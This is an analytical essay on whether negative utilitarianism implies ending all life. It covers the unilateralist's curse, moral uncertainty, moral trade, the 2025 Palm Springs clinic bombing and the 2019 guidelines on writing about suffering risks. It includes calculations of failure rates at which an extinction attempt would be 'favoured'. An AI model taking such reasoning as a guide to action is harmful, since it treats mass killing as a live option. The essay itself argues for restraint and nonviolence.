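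DiGiovanni denies that preventing extinction is robustly good, but he also argues against trying to make extinction more likely. An attempt could cause a catastrophe short of extinction, and it would discredit people who want to reduce suffering out of compassion. These positions are consistent because giving money to another cause leaves the chance of extinction roughly unchanged, while trying to bring extinction about adds violence and a large risk of failure.

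The debate about preventing extinction continues. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* was planned as a criticism of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, but one member of the team ended up agreeing with them. This team member expects AI that aims at creating value to be much more likely than AI that aims at creating the opposite. That wouldn't persuade an absolute negative utilitarian. During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), users debated whether it is better to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the futures in which we survive. One can favour improving the future without thinking that extinction would be good, and both Gloor and DiGiovanni recommend work to improve it.

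### If the facts were different

A negative utilitarian therefore has good practical reasons not to try to end all life. An attempt would very probably fail, and failure could easily make things worse. But if the failure rate were 50% instead of 90%, the same values would favor going ahead. A critic who raises that case is asking whether she has any other reason not to kill everyone. If she has only the practical reasons, she would have to admit that she would do it.

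She may protest that the failure rate will never be anywhere near 50%, but the critic can still worry that she will come to believe it is. If she believed the rate was 50% when it was really 90%, she would make the attempt and raise expected suffering from 100 to 108. She could also change her mind about what happens after a success. DiGiovanni needed to change only one ratio, from 40 to 10, to reverse the conclusion about whether humanity would relieve more suffering than it caused. Other people have reason to be uneasy if their lives depend on which guess she finds more convincing.

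*Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* is an online post that lists such arguments without endorsing them. In the comments, someone asked an antinatalist, who believes coming into existence is a harm, about a button that would painlessly end all life in the universe. The antinatalist asked in return about the counterpart for classical utilitarians, a "utilitronium shockwave" that would turn the universe into matter optimised for happiness. The first commenter wouldn't set it off, but "only because of epistemic humility", and might well do it if reasonably certain it would work and the universe contained only a few like-minded people. The antinatalist answered the original question by pointing to an essay on nonviolence.

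Another commenter didn't care whether there was a great argument for human extinction, and threatened to kill anyone who pursued it as the greatest good. A few comments can't show how common that reaction is, but better estimates of failure rates or of alien civilisations wouldn't reassure someone who has it. To answer the critic, a negative utilitarian needs a reason not to kill everyone that would still hold if the attempt were certain to succeed, and the criterion in step 1 doesn't give her one.

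## Acting alone on a contested moral view

If an attempt to end all life were certain to succeed, a negative utilitarian could no longer cite the risk of failure as a reason not to try. But she would still be one person deciding for everyone, and nearly everyone else would disagree with her. Philosophers and suffering-focused writers have given several reasons for restraint in that situation. Someone convinced that only suffering matters could accept most of them, but some would no longer apply once she didn't need anyone's cooperation.

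### When many people can act

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take a certain action alone, and each will do so if she thinks it would do more good than harm. If it would in fact do more harm than good, most of them may see this and hold back, but the action still happens if even one person wrongly thinks it would do more good. Harmful actions therefore happen too often, a tendency they call the unilateralist's curse.

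The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. The winner of an auction may have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) also begins with the winner's curse.

In the model, V is the true value of the action, and each person's estimate is V plus a random error. F(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. If V is negative, the probability that a given person wrongly thinks the action is good is:

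p = 1 − F(−V)

If N people make independent errors, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding to take a harmful action, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. When people are less reliable, a much smaller group creates a similar risk. If their errors in judging the action's value follow a bell curve, and its true value is one standard deviation below zero, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to act, and the chance that at least one of four people acts is about 50%.

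Among other historical cases, Bostrom and colleagues mention Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Someone who knows about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by asking what the action is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and decided against it. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each of two people should act only if her estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. She can also keep her opinion but let others decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". She might follow existing laws, call for a vote, or, if a vote is impractical, imagine how one would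 go.

It matters who gets to vote. Bostrom and colleagues mostly discuss votes among the people able to take the action, but they note that it might be morally better to include everyone the action affects. For ending all human life, that means at least all of humanity. In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, fewer than one in ten people said that human extinction in the next century would be good.

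One objection is that deferring to others would have prevented a lot of progress. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not at all clear their principle would have done more good than harm historically, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. But a society can tolerate some mavericks because it can recover and learn from most bad leaks and failed inventions, whereas nobody would be left to learn from a mistaken decision to kill everyone.

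A more serious limitation is that everyone in the model has the same aim. Suppose a negative utilitarian's neighbours oppose ending the world because they value happiness. Their opposition doesn't suggest that she has miscalculated the suffering, since they may agree with her about every fact and care about something she doesn't. To apply the curse here, she would also have to accept, perhaps, that moral judgements are prone to error and that disagreement is evidence of it. She could instead accept that people have a right to a say in whether they die, even if they are wrong about what matters, but that principle isn't part of negative utilitarianism.

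The curse does apply to negative utilitarians as a group, because they share an aim. In the earlier example, a failed attempt raised suffering from 100 units to 120, so an attempt made sense only if its chance of failure was below about 83%. Suppose the true chance of failure is 90%, and 100 negative utilitarians each have a 1% chance of estimating it at below 83%. The chance that at least one of them wrongly favours an attempt is again about 63%. So a negative utilitarian who finds the odds surprisingly good should suspect that she has misjudged them.

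The unilateralist's curse is a good reason for caution in the real world, but it depends on the possibility of error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that it is a mistake to think the curse applies to all agents. Someone who has already corrected for it may still conclude that she should act. Smart's ruler has nothing to correct for, because he alone has the weapon and he knows it will work.

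### Doubt about the theory

A negative utilitarian may also be wrong about what matters. Vinding argues against relying entirely on one moral theory because no single theory seems to answer every moral question well, thoughtful people hold different views, and giving weight to several theories protects against fanaticism.

He imagines someone who is 95% confident in one version of consequentialism and 5% confident in another, on which only the consequences we can realistically foresee matter. If the first yields no recommendation because the distant future is too uncertain, she can follow the second, even though she finds it much less plausible. The ruler's case is different because negative utilitarianism does yield a recommendation. If he is 95% confident in it and follows the theory he finds most plausible, he uses the weapon.

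His remaining doubt restrains him only if he also considers how much is at stake on each theory. Suppose using the weapon would prevent 100 units of suffering, and he gives a 5% chance to a theory on which killing everyone is terribly wrong. Preventing the suffering then has an expected value of 95 units. The possible wrong outweighs this if, on that theory, killing everyone is worse than 1,900 units of suffering, since 5% of 1,900 is 95.

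Philosophers disagree about whether such comparisons make sense. Neither theory specifies how many units of suffering a killing is worth, so the ruler could choose a number that gives him the answer he wants. The method can also work in the other direction. If someone thinks there is even a small chance that torture is infinitely worse than any loss of happiness, that view may dominate all her decisions.

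Still, a ruler who takes moral uncertainty seriously has a reason to wait. He may be able to use the weapon later if he becomes more confident, but once he uses it, he can never discover that he was wrong. This reason would apply even if he acted in secret and needed nothing from anyone. It doesn't apply to someone who is completely certain of negative utilitarianism, though it's hard to see what could justify such certainty about a theory that almost no philosopher accepts.

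Some people have more than one moral aim without being uncertain about any of them. Vinding's example is Brian Tomasik, a suffering-focused writer who devotes at least 40% of his resources to reducing suffering in the near term and the rest to reducing suffering across all time. Someone who cared in this way about both suffering and what other people want for themselves would have a reason to hold back even without any moral doubt, but she wouldn't be a strict negative utilitarian.

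### Bargaining with people who disagree

People with different values can often each get more of what they want by cooperating. In *Moral Trade* (2015), Toby Ord describes exchanges that are possible only because the parties disagree about morality. Someone who cares most about animals might give money to a charity for the poor if a friend who cares most about poverty stops eating meat. Both think the deal makes the world better. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Tomasik similarly argues that groups with different hopes for the future should compromise rather than fight for control of it.

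Such a compromise is possible about the future of humanity. Most people who want humanity to survive don't want it to build torture chambers or factory farms across the galaxy, so they could accept safeguards against the worst suffering without giving up much. In return, people who care most about suffering could support, or at least not obstruct, efforts to prevent extinction.

Suppose that such a deal would cut future suffering from 100 units to 90, and that an attempt to end the world would ruin the deal. A negative utilitarian would then favour an attempt only if its chance of failure were below 75%, compared with 83% without the deal. The possibility of a deal makes her more cautious, but she would still favour an attempt if she were confident enough that it would succeed.

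Her partners can do this calculation too. If they expect her to break the agreement as soon as her chances improve, they will offer her less or keep her under watch. Ord discusses this problem of trust, which is harder for moral trades than for ordinary ones because each party may need to know what the other would have done without the deal. So a negative utilitarian has a reason to become someone who keeps her agreements. If she succeeds, she will honour the deal even when breaking it would lead to less suffering. Honouring it would then be wrong by her own criterion, just as it was wrong by that criterion for the well-trained utilitarian to refuse to use the weapon.

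Reputation and retaliation are also good reasons not to try. A violent attempt would make people less willing to fund or even listen to anyone who worries about suffering, and governments would hunt down those involved. The online commenter who threatened to kill anyone pursuing extinction as the greatest good showed, on a small scale, the hostility an attempt would provoke. Someone who hopes to reduce suffering over several decades has a lot to lose from such a backlash.

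But if the ruler uses his weapon, no one will be left to impose these penalties by distrusting negative utilitarians or refusing to trade with them. So bargaining and reputation give people strong reasons to cooperate while they are weak, but much weaker reasons when they could impose their will on everyone, which is the situation critics worry about. The same is true of classical utilitarians who could replace humanity with happier beings.

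### Similar agents elsewhere

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld develops the argument that one's own decision is evidence of what similar agents elsewhere decide, which can give people a reason to cooperate even if they never have any contact. Suppose two strangers in separate rooms each decide whether to help the other. Helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the other person 3. Whatever the other does, each person is 1 unit better off refusing. But if they think so much alike that they are bound to make the same choice, both end up with 2 units if they help and nothing if they refuse.

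They don't have to be exact copies. If they choose the same way with probability q, someone who helps can expect 3q − 1 units, and someone who refuses can expect 3(1 − q), so helping is better if q is above two-thirds. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning, because the choice in one room has no effect on the choice in the other.

Oesterheld applies the idea to distant agents who reason as we do but have different values. If a negative utilitarian respects what others care about, this is some evidence that agents elsewhere will respect what she cares about, for instance by causing less suffering.

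Suppose Smart's ruler could prevent 100 units of suffering by killing everyone. If holding back would make him think a million distant agents were each 0.1 percentage points more likely to prevent 1 unit of suffering, he should expect them to prevent 1,000 more units in total, so he should not use the weapon. If each were only 0.005 percentage points more likely to do so, he should expect them to prevent only 50 more units, so he should use it.

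Unlike a fear of retaliation, this argument could restrain the ruler even though he can kill everyone within reach, because it doesn't depend on anyone on Earth finding out what he did. But few people would be reassured that he had put the weapon away because of a disputed decision theory and a guess about distant civilisations. A small change in his view of either could reverse his decision, and he might also wonder whether agents who share his values far outnumber those he would be cooperating with.

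### Acting from good character

Vinding's appeal to virtues doesn't require a calculation of this kind. He wrote it for people who feel clueless about the long-term effects of their actions. His example is a general whose soldiers are torturing people on a large scale. The general could stop them immediately, but his moral theories give no guidance because he can't predict the long-term effects. Vinding thinks he should stop the torture anyway, because a compassionate person would.

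Here Vinding treats virtue as a fallback for cases in which other moral views give no guidance. That wouldn't restrain Smart's ruler, because he knows exactly what the weapon will do and negative utilitarianism already implies that he should use it.

But Vinding also suggests that good character is simply more ethical, and someone who firmly believes this has a reason to behave decently even when she has all the power and no one would ever find out. This reason depends less on her circumstances than the others considered so far, but it takes her beyond negative utilitarianism, as a rule against killing would. Vinding mentions another justification, that people without good character may be more likely to do extremely harmful things. A negative utilitarian could accept this without changing her theory, but it would give her no reason to be virtuous in a case where killing everyone really would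 reduce suffering.

Virtues are also open to interpretation. Vinding says that a virtue-based approach typically has no simple rules and relies on good judgement. A ruler who has persuaded himself that death is a kindness might think he is like the general, because both have the power to end terrible suffering and refuse to look away. Most people would see that the general protects the victims from their torturers, while the ruler kills victims and torturers alike. Honesty and respect for other people's decisions would probably restrain the ruler better than compassion alone.

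### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, 25-year-old Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He died in the explosion, which injured four other people, according to OPB's *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died* (2025). *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that the blast gutted the clinic and shattered the windows of nearby buildings but harmed no embryos. Officials called the attack terrorism.

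An FBI official said that Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations", and a spokesperson added that the bureau was looking into evidence of antinatalist views. In June, the Department of Justice attributed the attack to pro-mortalism, antinatalism and "anti-pro-life ideology" in *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. It summed these up as the belief that people should not be born without their consent and that non-existence is best.

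The Los Angeles Times' *What we know about Guy Edward Bartkus* (2025) describes an unsigned website, apparently connected to the bombing, that also cited negative utilitarianism, along with promortalism, opposition to all human use of animals, and other views. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted in its early coverage that the FBI had not confirmed who made the site. Later commentators have treated it as Bartkus's own. Even if it was, a list of theories doesn't show which of them motivated him, or whether he had adopted any of them before he wanted to attack someone.

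Other things may also have influenced him. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes his interest in notorious acts of violence and his use of media to connect his own attack to earlier ones. He had also lost a close friend, who was shot dead the month before, according to the Long Beach Post's *Efilism, the ideology behind the Palm Springs bombing, has been spread online*. A prosecutor told the court that she may have persuaded the boyfriend charged with her murder to kill her, and the newspaper links her death to some of the same ideas. Grief, a wish for notoriety and a moral theory could all have played a part, and there is now no good way to tell how much each contributed.

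Federal prosecutors charged a second man, Daniel Park, with providing material support to terrorists. They alleged he had supplied Bartkus with chemicals and said he shared Bartkus's extremist views. Ding and colleagues add that the two met in fringe online forums. Park died in federal custody on 24 June 2025, according to McLaughlin (2025), in *Suspected Accomplice of Palm Springs Bomber Dies After Being Found Unresponsive*. The Seattle television station KIRO 7 also reported his death. He had not stood trial, so no court ruled on the allegations.

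### Antinatalism, promortalism and negative utilitarianism

Much of the coverage conflated views that have different implications for killing. *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) distinguishes antinatalism from two more radical views, efilism (from "life" spelled backwards) and promortalism. The table compares these views with negative utilitarianism.

| View | Central claim | What it implies about killing people who want to live |
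|---|---|---|
| Antinatalism | It is wrong to bring new sentient beings into existence | Nothing by itself |
| Efilism | It would be better if all sentient life ended | Efilists disagree about whether violence is justified |
| Promortalism | It is better for sentient beings to die sooner rather than later | Their deaths would be an improvement, though someone else may still have no right to cause them |
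| Negative utilitarianism | An act is right if and only if no available alternative leads to less suffering | It is right if no alternative would leave less suffering |

The philosopher David Benatar, whose *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) is the best-known defence of antinatalism, responded to the bombing in The Philosophical Salon. He grants that negative utilitarianism can lead to antinatalism, since a child who is never born cannot suffer. But he isn't a utilitarian, and his own arguments don't assume any particular ethical theory.

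Benatar rejects promortalism because he thinks death is a serious harm. Someone who dies may lose a great deal, whereas someone who never exists misses nothing. He also thinks killing people violates their right to decide for themselves whether their lives are worth continuing. He even defends a legal right to have children, although he considers it wrong to have them. An antinatalist can therefore have at least two firm reasons not to kill anyone.

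An absolute negative utilitarian can't use either of these reasons without changing her theory. She gives no weight to the good things that death takes away, and she recognises rights only as a means to reducing suffering. As Smart complained, she must regard a painless murder as a benefit to its victim. In that respect she is closer to promortalism than Benatar is. But she must also count the fear and grief that killing causes, and any suffering the victim would have prevented had he lived. A promortalist might think death is best for each person without believing that anyone should minimise total suffering.

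The Palm Springs bombing was probably wrong by the negative utilitarian's own standard. It injured people, frightened many others and destroyed a building where patients were seeking treatment. There is little reason to think that it prevented enough births or suffering to outweigh this harm. Someone who expected otherwise would have made the kind of error that the unilateralist's curse leads us to expect from the most confident member of a large group. This suggests that following the theory correctly would not have led to the bombing, although it does not clear the theory of all responsibility, because a person may act on it badly.

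Benatar complained that journalists had focused on antinatalism when promortalism was far more relevant. Futurism traced promortalism to negative utilitarianism but misdescribed that view as the principle of limiting human suffering while maximising pleasure, which is closer to classical utilitarianism. Benatar also objected to the word "nihilistic", since a nihilist thinks nothing matters and antinatalists care a great deal about avoiding harm. Baumgartner also distinguishes efilism from nihilism, though he places the bombing in a wider trend of attacks inspired by nihilistic ideas.

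The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) reports that an influential efilist video-maker denounced the attack. ASIS International cites the extremism researcher Brian Levin as saying that the antinatalist movement condemns violence. GNET, however, found that although not all efilists see themselves as violent, some prominent figures had justified violence.

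Suffering-focused organisations seem to have rarely responded in public, perhaps because few journalists connected them with the bomber. Some had argued for cooperation well before the bombing. For example, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes an essay called *Why altruists should be cooperative*.

Efilists who condemned the bombing still faced consequences for it. Reddit shut down its efilism forum within hours, according to The Independent. Members who hoped to persuade people by argument lost one of the main places to do it because of one man's act. The argument from reputation predicts this kind of harm, but the prospect of it evidently didn't deter Bartkus, who did not expect to survive.

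### People who might want to end humanity

Bartkus attacked a single clinic, but a few researchers have studied people who might want to kill everyone. In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, calls them omnicidal agents and asks who would press a "doomsday button" if one existed. Torres's candidates include people who believe a religious apocalypse is near, radical environmentalists who regard humanity as a disease, people with a violent grudge against the world, and people with moral views such as negative utilitarianism.

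Such a list helps readers see that someone might want to press the button for many different reasons. But negative utilitarians are included mainly because of what their theory implies, and people often fail to do what their theories imply. The other groups have a longer record of violence. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, combined apocalyptic prophecy with devotion to a leader who claimed supernatural powers.

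*Existential Terrorism* (2023), by Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman, considers whether such people could succeed. They conclude that several violent groups have shown an interest in destroying humanity, but their ambitions have far exceeded their abilities. A direct attack would require extraordinary capabilities. Terrorists might also sabotage efforts to prevent some other catastrophe, or damage society in a way that makes one more likely. Either would take less skill, but would threaten humanity's survival only in very unusual circumstances. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider the risk extremely low in the near to medium term.

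We can't tell from this research how dangerous negative utilitarians are. There are very few cases, and researchers choose them because something violent happened, so the research leaves out people who held the same views and hurt nobody. To estimate the risk, we would need to know how many people accept a theory, how many of them become violent, and how often otherwise similar people with different views become violent. Nobody seems to have these figures for negative utilitarianism or any other moral theory.

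Forum membership is a poor measure of how many people hold these views, because members may be curious visitors or opponents, and many people who hold the views never join a forum. The Independent reported that the efilism forum had over 12,000 members and the main antinatalist one over 230,000. Still, with one or two known bombers among so many people, interest in such ideas seems to be very weak evidence that someone is dangerous.

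A community can have reason to worry about an attack even if almost none of its members would attempt one. If each of 12,000 people independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting an attack, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 70%, by the same formula used for the unilateralist's curse. It would be unfair to treat any one of them as a likely terrorist. But people who write for such an audience can't assume that every reader will be as restrained as they are, which is one reason some of these writers agreed in 2019 on guidelines for writing about future suffering.

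## The 2019 guidelines on how to write about suffering risks

In 2019, staff at the Effective Altruism Foundation worried that someone might read their work on future suffering, decide the world would be better off destroyed, and try to destroy it. They knew of no such case, but they wrote guidelines to make one less likely. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a companion document for longtermists, most of whom hope for a long and flourishing future. Both documents circulated privately at first.

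### What the foundation asked for

Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, name three beliefs that they consider dangerous in combination:

- Negative future: on its current course, civilisation's future will probably contain more disvalue than value.
- Naive consequentialist unilateralism: one should always maximise expected value from one's own narrow perspective, whatever common sense or most other people say.
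- Taking ideas seriously: one should take one's explicit beliefs literally and look for creative, unconventional ways to act on them.

Someone who is pessimistic about the future, takes ideas seriously, and is willing to act unilaterally may never hurt anyone, but Vollmer and colleagues think the combination makes harmful action much more likely. They had already argued against unilateralism in other work, and they didn't want to discourage taking ideas seriously in general because it is central to effective altruism. So they asked people to promote pessimism about the future less.

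Some of the reasons in the 2019 guidelines would apply to anyone tempted to end all life, since an attempt would probably fail or backfire and would violate other people's rights. The guidelines also warn that AI alignment researchers might exclude suffering-focused people from their networks. They list joint research retreats, advice from senior researchers and better access to large donors as expected benefits of building trust instead. They describe many of their recommendations as worth following even if nobody reciprocates.

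Above all, Vollmer and colleagues wanted writers to make sure no reader came away thinking it might be good to cause human extinction. They advised writers to imagine their least sophisticated reader, and how people might garble the ideas when passing them on. They considered a text especially risky if it praised efforts to increase extinction risk, drew attention to the option of destroying the world, or suggested methods. They linked to Knutsson's *The World Destruction Argument* in this passage, apparently as an example of drawing attention to that option. They asked authors to reconsider publishing anything with such ideas at its core. In general, they recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall", and sharing more theoretical work privately among researchers.

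Vollmer and colleagues asked people who wanted to discuss the fundamental questions anyway to go beyond academic norms in presenting the best arguments against their own position, and to mention, where appropriate, that many effective altruists accept those arguments. The suggested reading included Beckstead's dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Writers should also promote cooperation, but choose honesty if the two conflicted. They should use graphic descriptions of suffering only where essential to the point, because such descriptions can provoke rash decisions and distort people's sense of what is likely.

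All this applied to personal blogs, social media, talks and scholarly publications alike.

Avoiding the promotion of a negative view of the future is harder than it may sound. For an absolute negative utilitarian, any future with suffering in it contains more disvalue than value. Vollmer and colleagues themselves wrote that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect a very positive future on empirical grounds, and that the best case for working on s-risks therefore depends on fairly strong moral assumptions or on how few people do such work. Some writers therefore could not promote pessimism less without also toning down their moral theory.

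### What Beckstead asked for

In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019), Nick Beckstead asked longtermist writers to acknowledge that humanity could survive and still have a deeply flawed future, perhaps one with a great deal of suffering. His examples included failures of AI alignment, conflict between advanced AI systems, and a single world power with bad principles. He asked writers not to imply that longtermism is only about preventing extinction, or that everything will be fine if humanity survives. He also asked them to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, for instance that future lives will be good on average.

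One request, in bold because it mattered especially to the foundation, was that writers should, where appropriate, discuss ways to reduce astronomical harms, such as AI alignment approaches designed to limit the damage. But Beckstead recommended this only if writers were comfortable doing so, thought it plausibly helpful, had an audience open to unusual ideas, and followed the foundation's guidelines.

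He also encouraged writers to mention ideas that count against extremism, such as moral uncertainty, moral trade and the unilateralist's curse. He warned that discussing matters of cosmic importance in consequentialist terms could lead people to do harm, a warning that applies to classical utilitarians as much as to negative ones. Like the foundation, he wanted truth to come first. He thought it counterproductive for anyone to cite work they considered undeserving or to make an idea sound more plausible than they believed it was.

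Five organisations endorsed Beckstead's guidelines: Open Philanthropy, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. So did Bostrom, Ord, Shulman and the philosopher William MacAskill. Ord had written six years earlier that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world.

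### A shared rule against violence

Both documents contain nearly the same section on violence. It says that exactly what makes violence, deception or promise-breaking wrong is uncertain, but that almost everyone recognises clear cases. Both documents rule out straightforward and severe violations of common-sense ethics that involve violence. This rule covers robbing a bank at gunpoint to donate the money, but not stealing a laptop for the same purpose, since the theft involves no violence. Beckstead adds that many of the acts outside the rule are still wrong. He leaves open the case of an activist who breaks into a factory farm to rescue hens and severely injures a guard while defending herself.

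The guidelines call it highly dubious that such violence could ever be part of the best plan for reducing s-risks or extinction risks, but reject it regardless. They say that people who commit or advocate it are unwelcome in the authors' community. The authors also wanted to hear about anyone seriously considering it, though that alone would not be a reason to exclude someone.

If killing everyone painlessly counts as violence, a negative utilitarian who accepted this rule would have a reason independent of negative utilitarianism not to use the weapon in Smart's example. Knutsson, who became the guidelines' main critic, also holds that one should behave well, so the later dispute was not about whether violence is acceptable.

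### What each side gained and gave up

Stefan Torges, one of the foundation's two directors, sent both documents to Knutsson on 18 July 2019 and called them a "coordinated effort". In the message, which Knutsson later quoted, Torges admitted that the foundation would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". But he expected everyone to benefit because more widely read authors would take suffering-focused concerns into account. The foundation had already commented on important 80,000 Hours material and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk. Beckstead had also invited people to the foundation's research retreat in May, where 21 researchers on AI safety and strategy discussed how to prevent bad outcomes from AI.

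In return, the longtermist organisations could expect less public writing that might turn people against human survival. Their own message became less simple, because they had to explain why humanity should avoid certain terrible futures as well as why it should survive.

A commenter on the EA Forum objected that the trade was unequal. Classical utilitarians could easily mention astronomical suffering, since their own views already give them reason to worry about it, but suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own moral views. Vollmer replied that, under both documents, writers should acknowledge moral uncertainty and include arguments that matter to the other side. He also thought that suffering-focused writers would persuade a larger number of effective altruists if they were balanced.

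The commenter was right about the difference. Beckstead asked writers to flag their moral assumptions, but he didn't ask them to present the best arguments for a suffering-focused theory. Still, the deal looks good for someone who mainly wants more researchers to work on preventing s-risks, but worse for someone who wants to change people's minds about ethics, because the foundation had agreed to do less of that kind of writing.

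Knutsson also recalls an earlier attempt at compromise, in which Gloor and MacAskill discussed having effective altruists adopt the view that suffering matters perhaps two or three times as much as happiness. He doesn't know whether they agreed on anything. This would be a stranger bargain than the moral trades Ord describes. People can agree to eat less meat or give to a different charity without changing their opinions, but nobody can sincerely come to believe that suffering counts double because it would make a good compromise. The 2019 guidelines dealt only with what people published, which is easier to defend, although readers usually infer what a philosopher thinks from what she publishes.

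### Knutsson's criticism

Knutsson (2019) described the guidelines that October in an essay on what he saw as troubling behaviour in effective altruism. He had worked for the Foundational Research Institute and was by then a doctoral student at Stockholm University. He objected to secret coordination over which moral ideas people should mention in public. He understood the foundation's guidelines to bind people it employed or funded. He also says he was told, in essence, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed them.

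On 26 July, Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of *The World Destruction Argument*, which a journal had recently accepted, and offered to help. Knutsson refused, and Torges didn't pursue it. Knutsson thinks it is generally fine to suggest improvements to a paper, even at a late stage. He objected to this suggestion because he believed Torges had just made an agreement with Beckstead, whose moral views the paper challenged. Three days later, Knutsson proposed that the institute remove him from its website, which it did.

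Knutsson gives two more examples. In September, an EA Forum user quoted his paper in the discussion of "replacement" thought experiments. Knutsson says Vollmer told him he had spoken to the user beforehand and might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. Torges also contacted a philosophy professor about a seminar arguing that it isn't unreasonable to think extinction would be good overall. Knutsson writes that he doesn't know what Torges said, but that a warning about extremists would have been fine.

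Readers have only Knutsson's account of most of these exchanges, and he published it without first asking the people he criticised to respond. When several EA Forum users complained, he answered that he lacked the time, feared for his safety, and could not have taken some of the replies at face value. Even on his account, the pressure was fairly mild, since Torges accepted his refusal and the forum post went ahead. But a polite suggestion carries more weight when it comes from someone with money to give out, and a young researcher with no other funding might have found it harder to refuse.

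Knutsson doesn't attribute bad intentions to anyone at the foundation, but he doubts that fear of violence was the only motive. He argues that Beckstead, Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord had all promoted consequentialist ideas, and that such ideas can also justify killing everyone to make room for happier beings. He suspects that they worried mainly about killing that would prevent a vast and valuable future.

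That may be true without being sinister. Someone who thinks the future could be enormously valuable will worry most about people who might want to prevent it. Beckstead also warned his own side about naive consequentialism and applied the rule against violence to everyone. But the foundation asked suffering-focused writers to avoid drawing attention to world destruction, and Beckstead made no such request of classical utilitarians about replacement. If the worry is that readers may act on a dangerous argument, it's hard to see why only one of these arguments needs such care.

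### The grant

In July 2019, the same month Torges sent Knutsson the guidelines, Open Philanthropy awarded the foundation $1,000,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy's public grant page, *Effective Altruism Foundation* (2019), names Beckstead as one of two grant investigators. Beckstead had written one set of guidelines, and the foundation had written the other. Knutsson asked whether the money was partly meant to silence pessimistic views, and said he gathered from a manager at the foundation that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines.

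In October and November, Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether it had made the grant conditional on the guidelines, or had encouraged the foundation not to write favourably about the idea that the future will be bad. According to Knutsson, it replied that it had nothing to add to the grant page. He asked Torges similar questions, including whether Beckstead had wanted the guidelines to recommend his own dissertation. In the record of their exchange that Knutsson (2019) published in November, Torges first replied that he couldn't share more information, and then that the foundation wasn't interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue.

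The grant page doesn't mention the guidelines, but Open Philanthropy did state its general concern. It wrote that although it shared the aim of preventing suffering, such speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive without careful communication. It had therefore felt "ambivalent" about the foundation's work. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage the foundation and similar grantees to put more emphasis on objectives that people with different values share.

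In December 2019, the foundation said that it had worked with Beckstead on the guidelines and expected them to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and it gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. Its willingness to communicate differently therefore seems to have helped it get the money.

It doesn't follow that Open Philanthropy demanded silence in return. The foundation had begun writing its guidelines in March, four months before the award, and may have acted on its own fears of violence, to reassure a funder, or both. Even if the manager was right that there would have been no grant without the guidelines, Open Philanthropy might have taken them as a sign that the foundation had become easier to work with. There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy set an explicit condition or that Beckstead chose the recommended reading.

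Knutsson has a good complaint even if there was no condition. Beckstead had argued in his academic work that humanity's future has great expected value. He then had a say over money for an organisation that was asking people to write less about the opposing view. Such an arrangement should be public from the start, so that readers can judge whether it has affected what they read.

### Publication

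The foundation published its guidelines in December 2019, along with Beckstead's. It said it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the full text sooner, and acknowledged that some people in its network were unhappy with the outcome, but it continued to defend the substance of the guidelines. It believed it was responsible for ensuring that people who came to prioritise s-risks through its work also shared its commitment to cooperation and nonviolence.

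Knutsson believes the foundation had softened some of the wording by September. He could no longer open the version he saw in July, and the foundation wouldn't send it to him, so he could compare the September text only with his memory. He had asked, for example, whether the earlier version told writers to "strongly consider" citing certain texts. Without the July version, nobody outside the foundation can check how much changed after he complained.

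### Does silence prevent violence?

Vollmer and colleagues wanted fewer people to hold all three of the beliefs they considered dangerous. The table assumes that 10,000 people read about s-risks, that 30% of them take ideas seriously, and that the three beliefs are independent. It shows how many people would hold all three under different assumptions about what writers do.

| What writers do | Readers who think the future is negative | Readers who are naive unilateralists | Readers with all three beliefs |
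|---|---|---|---|
| Argue that the future is bad | 20% | 1% | 6 |
| Avoid the topic | 10% | 1% | 3 |
| Avoid the topic, including the arguments against acting alone | 10% | 2% | 6 |
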